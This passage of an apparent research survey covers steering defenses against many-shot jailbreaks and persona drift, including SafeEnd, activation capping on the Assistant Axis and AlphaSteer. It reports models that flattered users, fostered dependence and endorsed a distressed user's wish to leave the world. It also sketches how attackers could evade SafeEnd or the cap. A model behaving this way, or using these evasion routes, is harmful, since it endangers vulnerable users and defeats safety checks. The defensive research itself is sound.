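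This ΔW has rank one because it sends every input to a multiple of (2, 0). Other matrices would work too, such as one with the rows (2, 0) and (0, 0). Dherin and colleagues chose theirs because it has the smallest sum of squared entries. The identity is exact and doesn't depend on a simplified form of attention. When the team checked it in a ten-layer transformer, the two computations differed by about 0.000001.

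But the derivation doesn't depend on ΔA coming from a context. If a developer adds the steering vector (2, 0) to the same A with no context, the same ΔW reproduces the effect. A weight change can also reproduce the effect of a random vector, or of a context that made the model worse at its task. Dherin and colleagues note that their result holds for any prompt and even for a model with untrained weights. If the identity were enough to make reading a context count as fine-tuning, steering and adding noise would count too.

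The weight change also depends on the query. Suppose a second query has A = (1, −1) and the same context produces ΔA = (0, 2). The ΔW from the first query sends (1, −1) to (0, 0), so it has no effect on the second query. The second query requires a different change, with rows (2, −2) and (1, −1). Ordinary fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all later questions, whereas this account requires a different set for every token.

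Dherin and colleagues tried to replace the query-specific changes with a single change fitted to as many as 100 queries. They used a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, predicting a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The single change worked better on new queries when it was fitted to more of them. A defender who wants a fixed correction needs something like this, but a one-layer model of linear functions is much simpler than a chat model reading 256 harmful answers.

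Dherin and colleagues also rewrite the weight change, which grows with each token, as steps of gradient descent. Any sequence of moves can be described this way, so the description adds less than it seems to. Suppose a weight goes from 1 to 5 and then to 2. Gradient descent subtracts the slope of an error function, so the function −4w for the first step and 3w for the second produce exactly these moves. Both functions come from working backward from the moves, so neither measures error on a task. Dherin and colleagues concede that the gradient form is a matter of algebra and point instead to an experiment on a transformer pretrained on linear regression. The implied weight changes closely matched the direction of those from real fine-tuning on the same examples, and both reduced the error in similar ways. The experiment didn't include a language model.

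In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries the attention output past the MLP step, so the exact identity needs a second term that adds ΔA itself. The team points out that this term works like a steering vector. In principle, a developer could cancel a context exactly by subtracting the right ΔA at every layer and token. But finding ΔA requires running the model both with and without the context, and the run without it already produces the answer the developer wants.

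### The evidence from language models

A more specific argument starts from simplified attention. Ordinary attention uses a function called softmax to turn its scores into shares that add up to 1. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, left it out. Each demonstration token i then adds a vector vᵢ to the output, multiplied by the match between its key kᵢ and the query q:

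output = W₀q + v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … = (W₀ + v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …)q

Here W₀q is the output without demonstrations. Gradient descent on a linear layer also adds one such product per example, made from an error signal and an input. The demonstrations therefore have the form of a weight update. Unlike the update in the rank-one identity, it is the same for every query.

The update has the same form as a gradient step, but it may not be one, because nothing so far requires vᵢ to be an error signal. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) showed that one layer of simplified attention can carry out a gradient step if its weights have suitable values, and that training small transformers on the task produced such values. But language models are trained on ordinary text, and their weights look different. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen,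 Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) calculated that the 2022 construction would need some matrices in LLaMA 7B to be more than 99.99% zeros, a far higher share than it found.

Dai and colleagues also tested two pretrained language models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review was positive. They compared putting up to 32 examples in the prompt with training the model on the same examples, once each and in the same order. Of the test answers that training corrected, prompting also corrected 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one.

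This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt worked much better than the training. On one sentiment task, the smaller model scored 70.5% unaided, 73.9% after training and 92.7% with examples in its prompt. The prompt must therefore have corrected at least three-quarters of the model's original mistakes. It would have corrected most of the mistakes that training corrected even if the two methods had nothing in common.

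The comparison of activations is more relevant to steering. For each attention layer, Dai and colleagues calculated the cosine of the angle between the change the prompt made to the layer's output and the change training made. A cosine of 1 means the two changes point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The averages were 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, compared with almost exactly 0 for random changes, so the directions were related, but not closely. With a cosine of 0.2, subtracting the best possible multiple of the training change would shorten the prompt's change by only about 2%. That might still help if the shared part controls the answer, but the experiment didn't test this.

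Even this similarity may have little to do with learning. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the measurements on the smaller model and found that Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to length 1 before subtracting, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the original output is (1, 0, 0), and two unrelated changes turn it into (1, 1.73, 0) and (1, 0, 1.73). The changes are at right angles, so their cosine should be 0. Scaling first gives (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.87). Subtracting (1, 0, 0) from each leaves (−0.5, 0.87, 0) and (−0.5, 0, 0.87), whose cosine is 0.25. Without the scaling, the average cosine for the smaller model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

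Deutch and colleagues then tested a model with random weights, which can't learn from context. Across five tasks, the average cosine similarity in outputs was about 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained model. On a separate measure, based on the change in attention scores, the trained model scored 0.22 and the untrained model 0.15. Most of the similarity in outputs therefore seems to come from the architecture or the prompts.

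They also noted that when a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, whereas in training, the update to a layer depends on error signals from later layers. When they altered the training so that each layer learned only from its own prediction of the next token, the average cosine rose from 0.10 to 0.17. This is still low, but it suggests that a modified version of the claim might be closer to the truth.

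Shen and colleagues used the order of the examples to argue against the strong form. Standard gradient descent averages over all the examples in a batch, so their order makes no difference, but in-context learning is known to be sensitive to order. The team gave LLaMA 7B eight examples in ten different orders. Its output varied more across orders when it read the examples in a prompt than when it trained on them, even with variants of gradient descent for which order can matter. The two methods also favored different words. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped more between two prompts with the same examples in different orders than between a prompt and a fine-tuned model.

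Fine-tuning also needed far more data than prompting. On a news-classification task, the fine-tuned model was right 42% of the time after eight examples and 69% after 512, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to what a prompt achieves with far fewer. They suggest that examples in a prompt may mostly help the model recognize a task it already knows. If harmful demonstrations also work like this, a many-shot attack mostly brings out a readiness to comply that the model already had.

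These experiments aren't an entirely fair test of the strong claim. Shen and colleagues trained for 200 passes over at most eight examples, which risks overfitting, while the theory covers only one or a few steps. Other studies have compared fine-tuning and in-context learning on models of different sizes, a problem noted in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026). Shen and colleagues accept that an equivalence for every pretrained model and every task may be too much to expect, and that a narrower one could still hold.

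Context may not have a single effect that training could match. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply the path of activations bends from one token to the next in Gemma 2 27B. In one task, the model read random walks on a hidden six-by-six grid of words. As the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the path became straighter and the model got better at predicting which words were neighbors. With question-and-answer examples, the path straightened only in the repeated parts of the template, and the straightening didn't correlate with whether the model solved the task.

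The team concludes that models switch between several mechanisms depending on the task. Straightness is an indirect measure, and a single learning process could affect it differently on different tasks. Still, a many-shot attack is a list of questions and answers, so findings from linear regression or word grids may not apply to it.

### Vectors taken from fine-tuned models

A developer can take the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's and use it as a steering vector. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior also starts to misbehave in unrelated areas.

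They trained Qwen3.5 27B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Then they ran the original and the trained model on the same programming requests, averaged the difference in activations, and added three times this vector to the original model. They added it at four middle layers while the model read a prompt and during the next three steps of writing. They did much the same with five other models and, as a control, repeated the procedure with secure code. The table gives the percentage of answers to 313 harmful requests that were both harmful and coherent:

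| Model | Training data | Original model | Trained model | Original plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Insecure code | 0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Insecure code | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Insecure code | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Secure code | 0 | 9.9 | 0 |

The requests were unrelated to programming. Across this benchmark and a second one, the insecure-code vector led Qwen3.5 27B to comply in all 16 categories of harm, including disinformation and financial advice. One direction per layer can evidently carry a broad harmful effect of training, which gives the weak form some support.

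But the vector poorly reproduces the effects of the training it came from. Training Llama on insecure code made it slightly safer on these requests, yet the vector from that training made a fifth of the answers harmful. After training on secure code, the model gave some harmful answers, but the corresponding vector caused none.

The steering strength also had to be well above the measured difference. In another test on Qwen3.5 27B, with steering applied to the first 16 layers, adding the vector at its natural size (m = 1) produced harmful answers to 0.3% of requests, compared with 37.4% at m = 2.5. At m = 5 the rate was zero, but only because almost everything the model wrote was incoherent.

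These vectors come from training, and Cao and colleagues didn't test whether harmful demonstrations in a prompt shift activations in the same direction. To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune a copy of a model on the same 16, 64 or 256 harmful answers that an attack places in the prompt. They could then compare the shifts caused by fine-tuning and by the prompt at the same token, and subtract the fine-tuning vector from the original model's activations during the attack. They would also need to repeat the comparison on an untrained model, since Deutch and colleagues found that a modest cosine similarity can appear without any learning.

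### A defense derived from the fine-tuning view

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* applies the fine-tuning view to many-shot jailbreaking to motivate a defense called SafeEnd. The defense did very well in the team's tests, but the theory does little to explain why.

To see how activations drift, the team first found the two directions in which they varied most across harmful and harmless prompts given without demonstrations. Along these directions, they plotted the activation at the last token of one harmful question after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful demonstrations. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the points started among the harmful prompts and moved in order toward the harmless ones, reaching them by 16 demonstrations.

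The team interprets this as a series of small training updates adding up, but other explanations also fit the plot. If the model treats demonstrations as evidence about which character it is playing, as Bigelow and colleagues proposed, its activations should also drift steadily. The plot includes no harmless demonstrations for comparison, so part of the movement may come just from a longer prompt full of answered questions. The model also doesn't necessarily comply once its activations reach the harmless side. At 32 shots, twice as many as in the plot, Qwen still gave harmful answers to only 22% of requests.

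The formal argument relies partly on the rank-one identity, which can't distinguish a harmful context from any other added vector. The rest of it works out how a small training step on N harmful examples would move the activation Z for a question x:

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

Here η is the step size and gᵢ is the contribution of example i. The formula is a standard approximation for the effect of training. To extend it to reading, the team defines the activation after reading the examples as the activation after the training step, so the derivation assumes the equivalence it is supposed to prove.

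Even with that assumption, the formula doesn't predict that the attack gets stronger with more shots. Suppose η is 0.1 and every example contributes −2. One example moves the activation by 0.2. Sixteen examples add up to −32, but the formula divides by 16, so the average is still −2 and the activation still moves by 0.2. More examples make the average steadier, but not larger. For the shift to grow, η would have to rise with N, or later examples would have to contribute more.

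An earlier equation in the same argument adds up the training updates without dividing by N. With the same invented numbers, the shift would grow from 0.2 at one shot to 3.2 at 16 and 51.2 at 256. But the approximation holds only for small changes, so it becomes less reliable where the attack is strongest. The measured attack didn't grow like this either, since Llama's success rate peaked at 64 shots in tests of up to 256.

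SafeEnd adds the same exchange to the end of every prompt, in which a user asks "How can I bypass system security checks?" and the assistant declines. The team argues that this refusal acts as a training update in the opposite direction from the update produced by harmful examples in the prompt. They think one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because safety training has gathered refusals into a small region of activation space, which would make the refusal's update unusually strong. The team doesn't report measuring the size of either update.

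They tested SafeEnd against two many-shot attacks and two multi-turn attacks, using two sets of harmful requests. On Llama, they report that the attacks' average success rate fell from 76.7% to 2.8%, though the separate results in their table average 2.3%. On Qwen, it fell from 45.2% to 1.9%. Two defenses that fine-tune the model reduced Llama's rate only to 33.3% and 30.3%. On GPT-4o, where they could change only the prompt, SafeEnd cut Crescendo's success rate on one set of requests from 100% to zero.

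Some of the reported shot counts are inconsistent. The main table gives undefended success rates at 32 shots of 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen. The discussion of longer attacks gives the same numbers for Llama at 64 shots and Qwen at 256, and puts Qwen's rate at 32 shots at 22%. The table therefore probably overstates the attack's success at 32 shots, and so also overstates how much SafeEnd reduces it. The reduction is still large. From 32 to 256 shots, the defended success rate never rose above about 4% for Llama or Qwen, and it was even lower for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

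### Why the last position works

The team also tried putting the refused request in different places. These are the success rates on Llama, in percent, with HarmBench and AdvBench as the two sets of requests:

| Position of the refused request | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 63.5 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 86.2 |
| Start | 58.0 | 69.0 | 71.5 | 80.3 |
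| Middle | 42.5 | 51.2 | 55.8 | 63.0 |
| End, after the harmful question | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

The team's formula adds the harmful shift and the corrective shift, so their order shouldn't matter, yet the team sees the advantage of the last position as support for the theory. The formula also places both shifts in the activation of the harmful question. In a model that attends only backward, text after the question can't change the question's activations. A refusal at the start or in the middle can change them, but it had much less effect in those positions.

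A refusal at the end of the prompt can influence only the model's answer. A simpler explanation is that models often give extra weight to recent text, which here is an assistant refusing a request. The fine-tuning account could still fit the position results if later updates count for more, as they sometimes do when a model trains on examples one at a time, so these results can't settle which explanation is right. Recording the activations just before the answer, with and without SafeEnd, would have helped, but the team measured the drift only in undefended prompts.

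Older results favor recency as the explanation. Anil and colleagues nearly eliminated the attack by placing a warning around the prompt, even though the warning contained no example of a refusal for the model to train on. Placing 20 refusals before the attack helped only a little, much like SafeEnd at the start. A clean comparison would append either the refused request or a plain reminder of the same length to the same attacks. If the reminder worked equally well, the result could be explained without a corrective update.

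With SafeEnd, a model could also score as safe by ignoring the harmful question. The last request in the prompt is the one about security checks, which the prompt already shows being refused, and the model could continue from there. But the same text did little damage on ordinary tasks. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%, so the model must usually return to the earlier question when it is harmless.

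SafeEnd changes the activations only by changing the prompt, so its success isn't evidence that steering works. It does raise the standard that steering has to meet. A host can use SafeEnd without access to the model's internals, and it added about 0.05 seconds on a 64-shot prompt.

It is less clear how far the result extends. Even with 256 shots, the test prompts were probably much shorter than the longest contexts models can accept. The team lists average prompt lengths of about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens for models, some of which accept 200,000 tokens or a million. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 1.6 percentage points, and scores on two long-document benchmarks fell by less than one point. But the team didn't separately measure whether the models still learned from a long list of harmless examples.

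The team also reports no attack designed against SafeEnd and leaves more adaptive adversaries to future work. The appended exchange is public and never changes, so an attacker could prepare for it, for instance by telling the model in advance to ignore anything after the question.

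## Persona drift and activation capping

Steering's best results in long conversations have been against persona drift, not many-shot attacks. The method, activation capping, applies a larger correction the further a model drifts from its usual character. But it controls only one direction in activation space, and nobody appears to have tried it on a prompt full of harmful examples.

### Instructions that wear off

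The first careful measurements of drift were of personas assigned by a system prompt. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B different instructions, such as to reply in French or to be joyful, and had them talk for eight rounds. To test one copy at a given round, they replaced the other's latest message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program, such as one that detects French. Across 200 conversations, the tested copy followed its own instructions less as the rounds went on, and gradually began to follow its partner's instructions, which it had never seen.

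Li and colleagues suspected that the model's attention to its system prompt was declining. In one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the prompt's share of attention dropped sharply between the model's turns but stayed roughly level while the model wrote an answer. If the share had fallen only because the text was getting longer, it would also have fallen during the answers. They acknowledge showing only that attention to the prompt and compliance with it decline together.

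The paper's remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, leaving 80% for all other text. This slowed the drift, but stronger settings lowered MMLU accuracy more. Repeating the system prompt during the conversation worked better in late rounds, though it took up space in the context window.

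Neither remedy can do much for a character that comes from training, because there is no prompt to attend to or repeat.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues looked for that trained character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, including consultant, jester, ghost and demon, and had each model answer 240 questions in every role, with five versions of the prompt. An AI judge picked out the answers in which the model fully played its part. The team averaged the activations over each role's answers, then did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

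v = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average of the role activations)

A high projection onto this axis means the model is close to its default character.

This subtraction would produce a direction even if the roles had nothing in common, so a second result matters more. The team also calculated the main direction in which the roles differed from one another, which ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants. The calculation didn't include the default assistant, yet the assistant lay near the extreme end of that direction. At the middle layer of all three models, the cosine between this direction and the Assistant Axis was above 0.71.

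The axis seems to partly predate assistant training. When the team added it to the activations of two base models, which had learned only to continue text, the models more often described their purpose as that of a therapist or consultant and less often as religious.

Distance from the default assistant persona is only loosely related to harm. The team had Qwen answer an innocuous question in one of the 275 roles, then asked it a harmful one. Models further from the assistant end gave more harmful answers, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance explains at most about a quarter of the variation. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end, which is the main argument for keeping a model there.

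### Which conversations cause drift

To study drift without an attacker, Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users with invented backgrounds and problems. Each simulated user had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with each target model in each of four domains. Whichever model played the user, all three target models stayed stable in coding and writing conversations and drifted in therapy-like and philosophical ones, except that Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing when users asked for a particular creative voice.

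The simulated users may have contributed to the drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* paired different models in 20-turn debates and found that they shifted toward each other's styles, with some models much more influential than others. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. That study compared the text of the answers, not activations, but a model talking to GPT-5 may also pick up some of GPT-5's habits. Using three simulated users makes it unlikely that one model's quirks explain the whole pattern, though only a study with people could show how much drift people cause.

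In a regression on about 15,000 user messages, the meaning of the latest message predicted the model's position on the axis fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is a perfect prediction), but it barely predicted how that position had changed since the previous answer (R² of 0.10). The average curves for therapy and philosophy slope downward, which suggests that drift builds up turn by turn, but the regression complicates that interpretation.

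Suppose that a technical question always puts the model at 10 on the axis and an emotional disclosure always puts it at 2. A conversation with two technical questions, two disclosures and another technical question gives 10, 10, 2, 2, 10. The latest message predicts each position but not the change from the previous one, since the first disclosure lowers the position by 8 and the second leaves it the same. If each disclosure instead lowered the model's position by 2 points, the latest message would predict the change but not the position. The measured results look more like the first case, so the downward curves may mean that users' messages became more emotional or philosophical, rather than that the model was drifting from its default by itself.

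The regression doesn't settle this. It pooled the four domains, so part of its success could come just from distinguishing therapy messages from coding messages. The team also points out that the latest message depends on what the model said earlier.

One of their case studies shows that drift can reverse. A user told Qwen to play an information broker who arranges insider trading, and its position dropped far from the default. It then gave harmful answers to several requests. After the user asked a series of ordinary questions about researching investments, the position returned to the normal range. The next harmful request was for help with a fake passport, and Qwen refused it in half of the repeated runs.

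The conversation history still has its own effect. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes an experiment on a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as a conscious being. A model stores keys and values from earlier tokens so that later tokens can attend to them. The experiment shifted only the stored values for the model's own past answers toward the assistant end of the axis, without changing the text. Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. On twelve other questions, the edit lowered its average score for acting like the conscious character from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

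So the model was partly rebuilding its persona by attending to its own earlier answers, much as attention can restore a subtracted task signal. The paper calls these results preliminary. If they hold up, developers should apply capping from the first turn, because if capping starts after the model has drifted, the drifted answers remain stored and the model can still attend to them.

### A correction that grows with the drift

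Activation capping sets a minimum for the projection onto the axis. In the formula from Lu and colleagues, h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and τ is the minimum:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 10. If the projection is 14, then ⟨h, v⟩ − τ is 4, and the smaller of 4 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the projection is 4, the difference is −6, and subtracting −6v adds 6 along the axis, which raises the projection to 10. If the projection is −20, the formula adds 30.

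To compare this with a fixed push of 6, let the first entry of each activation below be its projection onto the axis and the second its component in some other direction:

| Activation | After a fixed push of 6 | After capping at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| (14, 3) | (20, 3) | (14, 3) |
| (4, 3) | (10, 3) | (10, 3) |
| (−20, 25) | (−14, 25) | (10, 25) |

Capping is the only intervention along the axis that suits all three activations, so the argument that a fixed steering strength only delays a takeover doesn't directly apply to capping.

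Capping leaves the second entry alone, even when it has grown from 3 to 25. If that component also makes harmful behavior more likely, a longer context can still produce the behavior. In the earlier invented case, the log-odds of the behavior are −6 + √N after N harmful examples. If three-quarters of the examples' effect runs along the axis, capping that removed all of this part and changed nothing else would leave −6 + (√N)/4, moving the crossover from 36 examples to 576. This is better than a fixed push because it reduces the growth itself, but it stops the growth only if the entire effect runs along the axis.

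The axis probably doesn't capture everything about a model's character. Lu and colleagues needed 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, to explain 70% of the variation among roles, and they doubt that the assistant persona is fully linear.

### Settings and results

Capping at one layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80, at every token. The team reports no capping results for Gemma. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in 912,000 sample answers, both default and role-playing. The percentiles appear to start at the assistant end, since the team describes the 1st as stricter than the 25th.

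This threshold is close to the default assistant's average projection. Many of the activations in ordinary answers must fall below that average, so capping probably adjusts them slightly too, and acts more often than one would expect from the formula.

The main test used 1,100 pairs, each combining a harmful question with a system prompt that assigns a persona likely to answer it. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, so with it they would still succeed roughly a quarter to a third of the time.

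The team found no overall loss of performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised a few scores. But the team tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and chose the one with the best results on these same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so performance on new ones may be somewhat worse.

None of the benchmarks requires the model to play a character, the legitimate use that capping seems most likely to damage. The insider-trading conversation is mildly reassuring, because the capped Qwen still accepted the role of broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. It is still unknown whether a capped model can write a convincing villain.

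The team also replayed conversations that had gone badly. In one, a user came to believe they had awakened a conscious mind in Qwen and said their relatives were worried. Qwen encouraged the belief and called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and steered the user toward healthier behavior. In another conversation, Qwen promised exclusive companionship to a user who was withdrawing from other people. With capping, it suggested contact with others.

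In the most serious case, a user in emotional distress talked with Llama. As the conversation went on, the uncapped model claimed a special relationship with the user and eventually endorsed a wish to leave the world behind. The capped model identified the user's messages as signs of serious distress.

These replays reused the user's messages from the original conversation unchanged. This controls the comparison, but it means the user was answering things the capped model never said. A person encouraged by the model to call a relative might calm down, leave, or argue harder. A replay also can't show whether the capped model would hold its position against a user who noticed its resistance and changed approach.

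### When the user can answer back

Two later studies let a simulated user respond to the steered model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty and compassion. They compared steering by a fixed amount with two methods that steer only when a token's projection is below a boundary.

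One method moves every token on the bad side of the boundary to the same target on the good side. This is capping with a target higher than the trigger. The other method reflects each token's projection across the boundary. With a boundary of 10 and a full reflection, a projection of 4 becomes 16 and −20 becomes 40, so the tokens that started out worst end up furthest on the good side.

All three methods restored honesty over 5 turns and compassion over 10, with another copy of the model playing the user. In the compassion test, only the fixed push made the text less coherent as the conversation went on. It also led to the most repetition and damaged general abilities the most.

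A threshold doesn't guarantee that ordinary text is safe. When Herbster and colleagues used the method that moves tokens to a target for honesty on Llama, it reduced general abilities because many neutral prompts fell near or below the boundary. Testing over ten turns against a fixed system prompt is also much weaker than testing with a prompt that keeps growing. Still, the study is the best evidence so far that a correction proportional to the drift does less harm than a constant one while someone is responding to the model.

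In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward one of two reasonable values, such as personal autonomy or security, while a simulated user argued for the other over ten turns. The models usually favored the value they were originally biased toward, whether the steering or the user was promoting it. Effects that looked successful in the first turns often faded or reversed.

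For example, when the team steered Llama 3.1 70B toward power and the user argued for concern for others, the model shifted toward the user's position between the first and last turns. It shifted by 1.53 points on a standardized scale with a system prompt, 0.35 with a fixed steering vector and 0.73 with a vector whose strength adapted to the model's activations. Overall, activation steering led to less reversion than prompting, but it made some conversations incoherent.

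The adaptive method in this study differs from capping. Liscio and colleagues multiply the steering strength by a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the activation moves away from the target. The correction can never exceed the full strength, so a large enough shift in the context can still overwhelm it, just as it can overwhelm steering of a fixed strength. Both values in their experiment were legitimate, so the results are better evidence of how well steering withstands pressure than of safety.

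### Real coding sessions

Coding conversations looked stable in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but real coding sessions can run far longer than 15 turns. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions between programmers and coding agents, including one with 9,643 agent steps. They copied the context at various points, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favorite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

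An AI judge rated how much each answer sounded like the usual assistant, from 0 to 3. In the main comparison of one long session with filler, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Some reasoning models drifted strongly and others only weakly. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted the most, by 1.2 points, while GPT-6 hardly drifted.

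The drift was already there at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly, so it didn't accumulate with length. It persisted after compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a session with a summary. Parts of other sessions, or the same session in shuffled order, caused about as much drift as the original. This fits the idea that a model's character depends more on the kind of text in its context than on the number of turns.

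These results don't flatly contradict the earlier ones. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues asked it about itself and its tastes afterward. A model could stay close to its default while debugging and still answer a personal question differently. Naming Python as a favorite language also isn't harmful. The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge's scores dropped by an average of 0.165 points, but the combined scores of two judges showed no clear drop.

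Steering along the one direction that Ding and colleagues tried didn't restore the scores, but inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens did on nearly all models. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the inserted text said that the model had no aesthetic preferences, and some of the questions were about its preferences. Other reminders worked about as well, so the exchange may make the model more compliant in general. Still, a few lines of text were enough, as with the warning for Claude 2.0.

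### One threshold, many languages

An activation cap that suits English may not suit other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the Assistant Axis for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. Their English axis, built from only 30 roles and 50 questions, had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original, so the axis replicates well. The other languages' cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

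The threshold transferred to other languages less well than the direction did. In all 30 other languages, the model's normal, undrifted state fell below the English threshold, and it fell furthest below in languages with little text on the web. Capping at the English threshold would therefore alter ordinary answers in all of them. Yoo and colleagues didn't run capping to see how the answers change, but a developer would be wise to set a separate threshold for each language.

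On a jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral character, adding a fixed multiple of an Assistant Axis to the model's activations reduced the rate of clear, useful help with harmful requests from 51% to 23% across nine languages. With strong steering, the English axis worked about as well as each language's own axis.

### Many-shot attacks and deliberate evasion

Lu and colleagues didn't test capping on many-shot jailbreaking, and there is reason to doubt that it would work. In their conversations, technical questions and practical how-to requests kept the model near the assistant end of the axis. A many-shot prompt is largely a list of such requests, which are harmful but answered helpfully in an assistant's voice. The model's projection onto the axis might therefore never fall below the cap, and capping would then do nothing as the model learned to comply. Demonstrations of a psychopath's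 opinions might well lower the projection, so the result could vary with the type of example.

Researchers could check this with little effort by recording the projection after 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256 harmful examples, before capping any activations. If the projection falls steadily, capping is worth testing at each length. If it stays level while the model becomes more compliant, they would need a different axis, perhaps one for refusal.

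An attacker who knew about the cap could exploit the same gap by avoiding strange characters and asking for harmful material in the style of a consultant's report. The code for building the axis is public, so anyone can run Qwen or Llama with the cap in place and search for prompts that get harmful answers without triggering it. They could start with the persona jailbreaks that still worked under capping. Lu and colleagues didn't test such attacks, since they took their jailbreaks from an existing collection that wasn't designed to get past a cap. They also switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so it is unknown whether reasoning before answering could move a capped model away from its default character.

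## Steering defenses for jailbreaks, their side effects and attackers who adapt

Newer steering defenses stop most short jailbreaks without making the model refuse harmless requests, which a constant push toward refusal can't do. But their developers tested them almost entirely on short prompts. Attackers who know about a defense can also do much better than a fixed set of attacks. One representation-based defense had a reported attack success rate of 0%, but an attacker who knew about it succeeded 46% of the time on average.

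### A constant push toward refusal

A fixed refusal vector moves every prompt by the same amount, whether or not anything has pushed the model toward compliance. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, measured what this costs. They turned 100 harmful questions into seven kinds of jailbreak, including role-play, ciphers and optimized nonsense strings. They also gave the models school mathematics problems and harmless questions that only sound dangerous. The table compares no defense, a fixed vector and the team's own method, in percent:

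| Model | Defense | Average attack success | Harmless questions answered | Mathematics solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 51 | 92 | 81 |
| | Fixed vector | 0 | 4 | 65 |
| | AlphaSteer | 7 | 91 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 79 | 97 | 96 |
| | Fixed vector | 0 | 72 | 1 |
| | AlphaSteer | 3 | 96 | 95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 75 | 82 | 79 |
| | Fixed vector | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 2 | 79 | 79 |

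The fixed vector stopped nearly every attack, but it made Llama refuse almost all of the harmless questions and left Qwen and Gemma unable to do mathematics.

One fix is to steer only when a prompt looks harmful, but this depends on detecting harmful prompts accurately. CAST, an earlier method that does this, scored zero on the mathematics problems with all three models, apparently because it mistook the problems for harmful requests.

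### Making the push depend on the prompt

AlphaSteer uses a matrix Δ to compute a separate steering vector from each activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ is the steering strength. Sheng and colleagues want Δh to be close to zero for benign prompts and close to a refusal vector r for harmful ones. They collect activations from benign prompts, find the directions in which those activations have almost no component, and build a matrix P that keeps only those directions. They then set Δ = MP and choose M so that Δ maps the activations of harmful prompts as close to r as possible.

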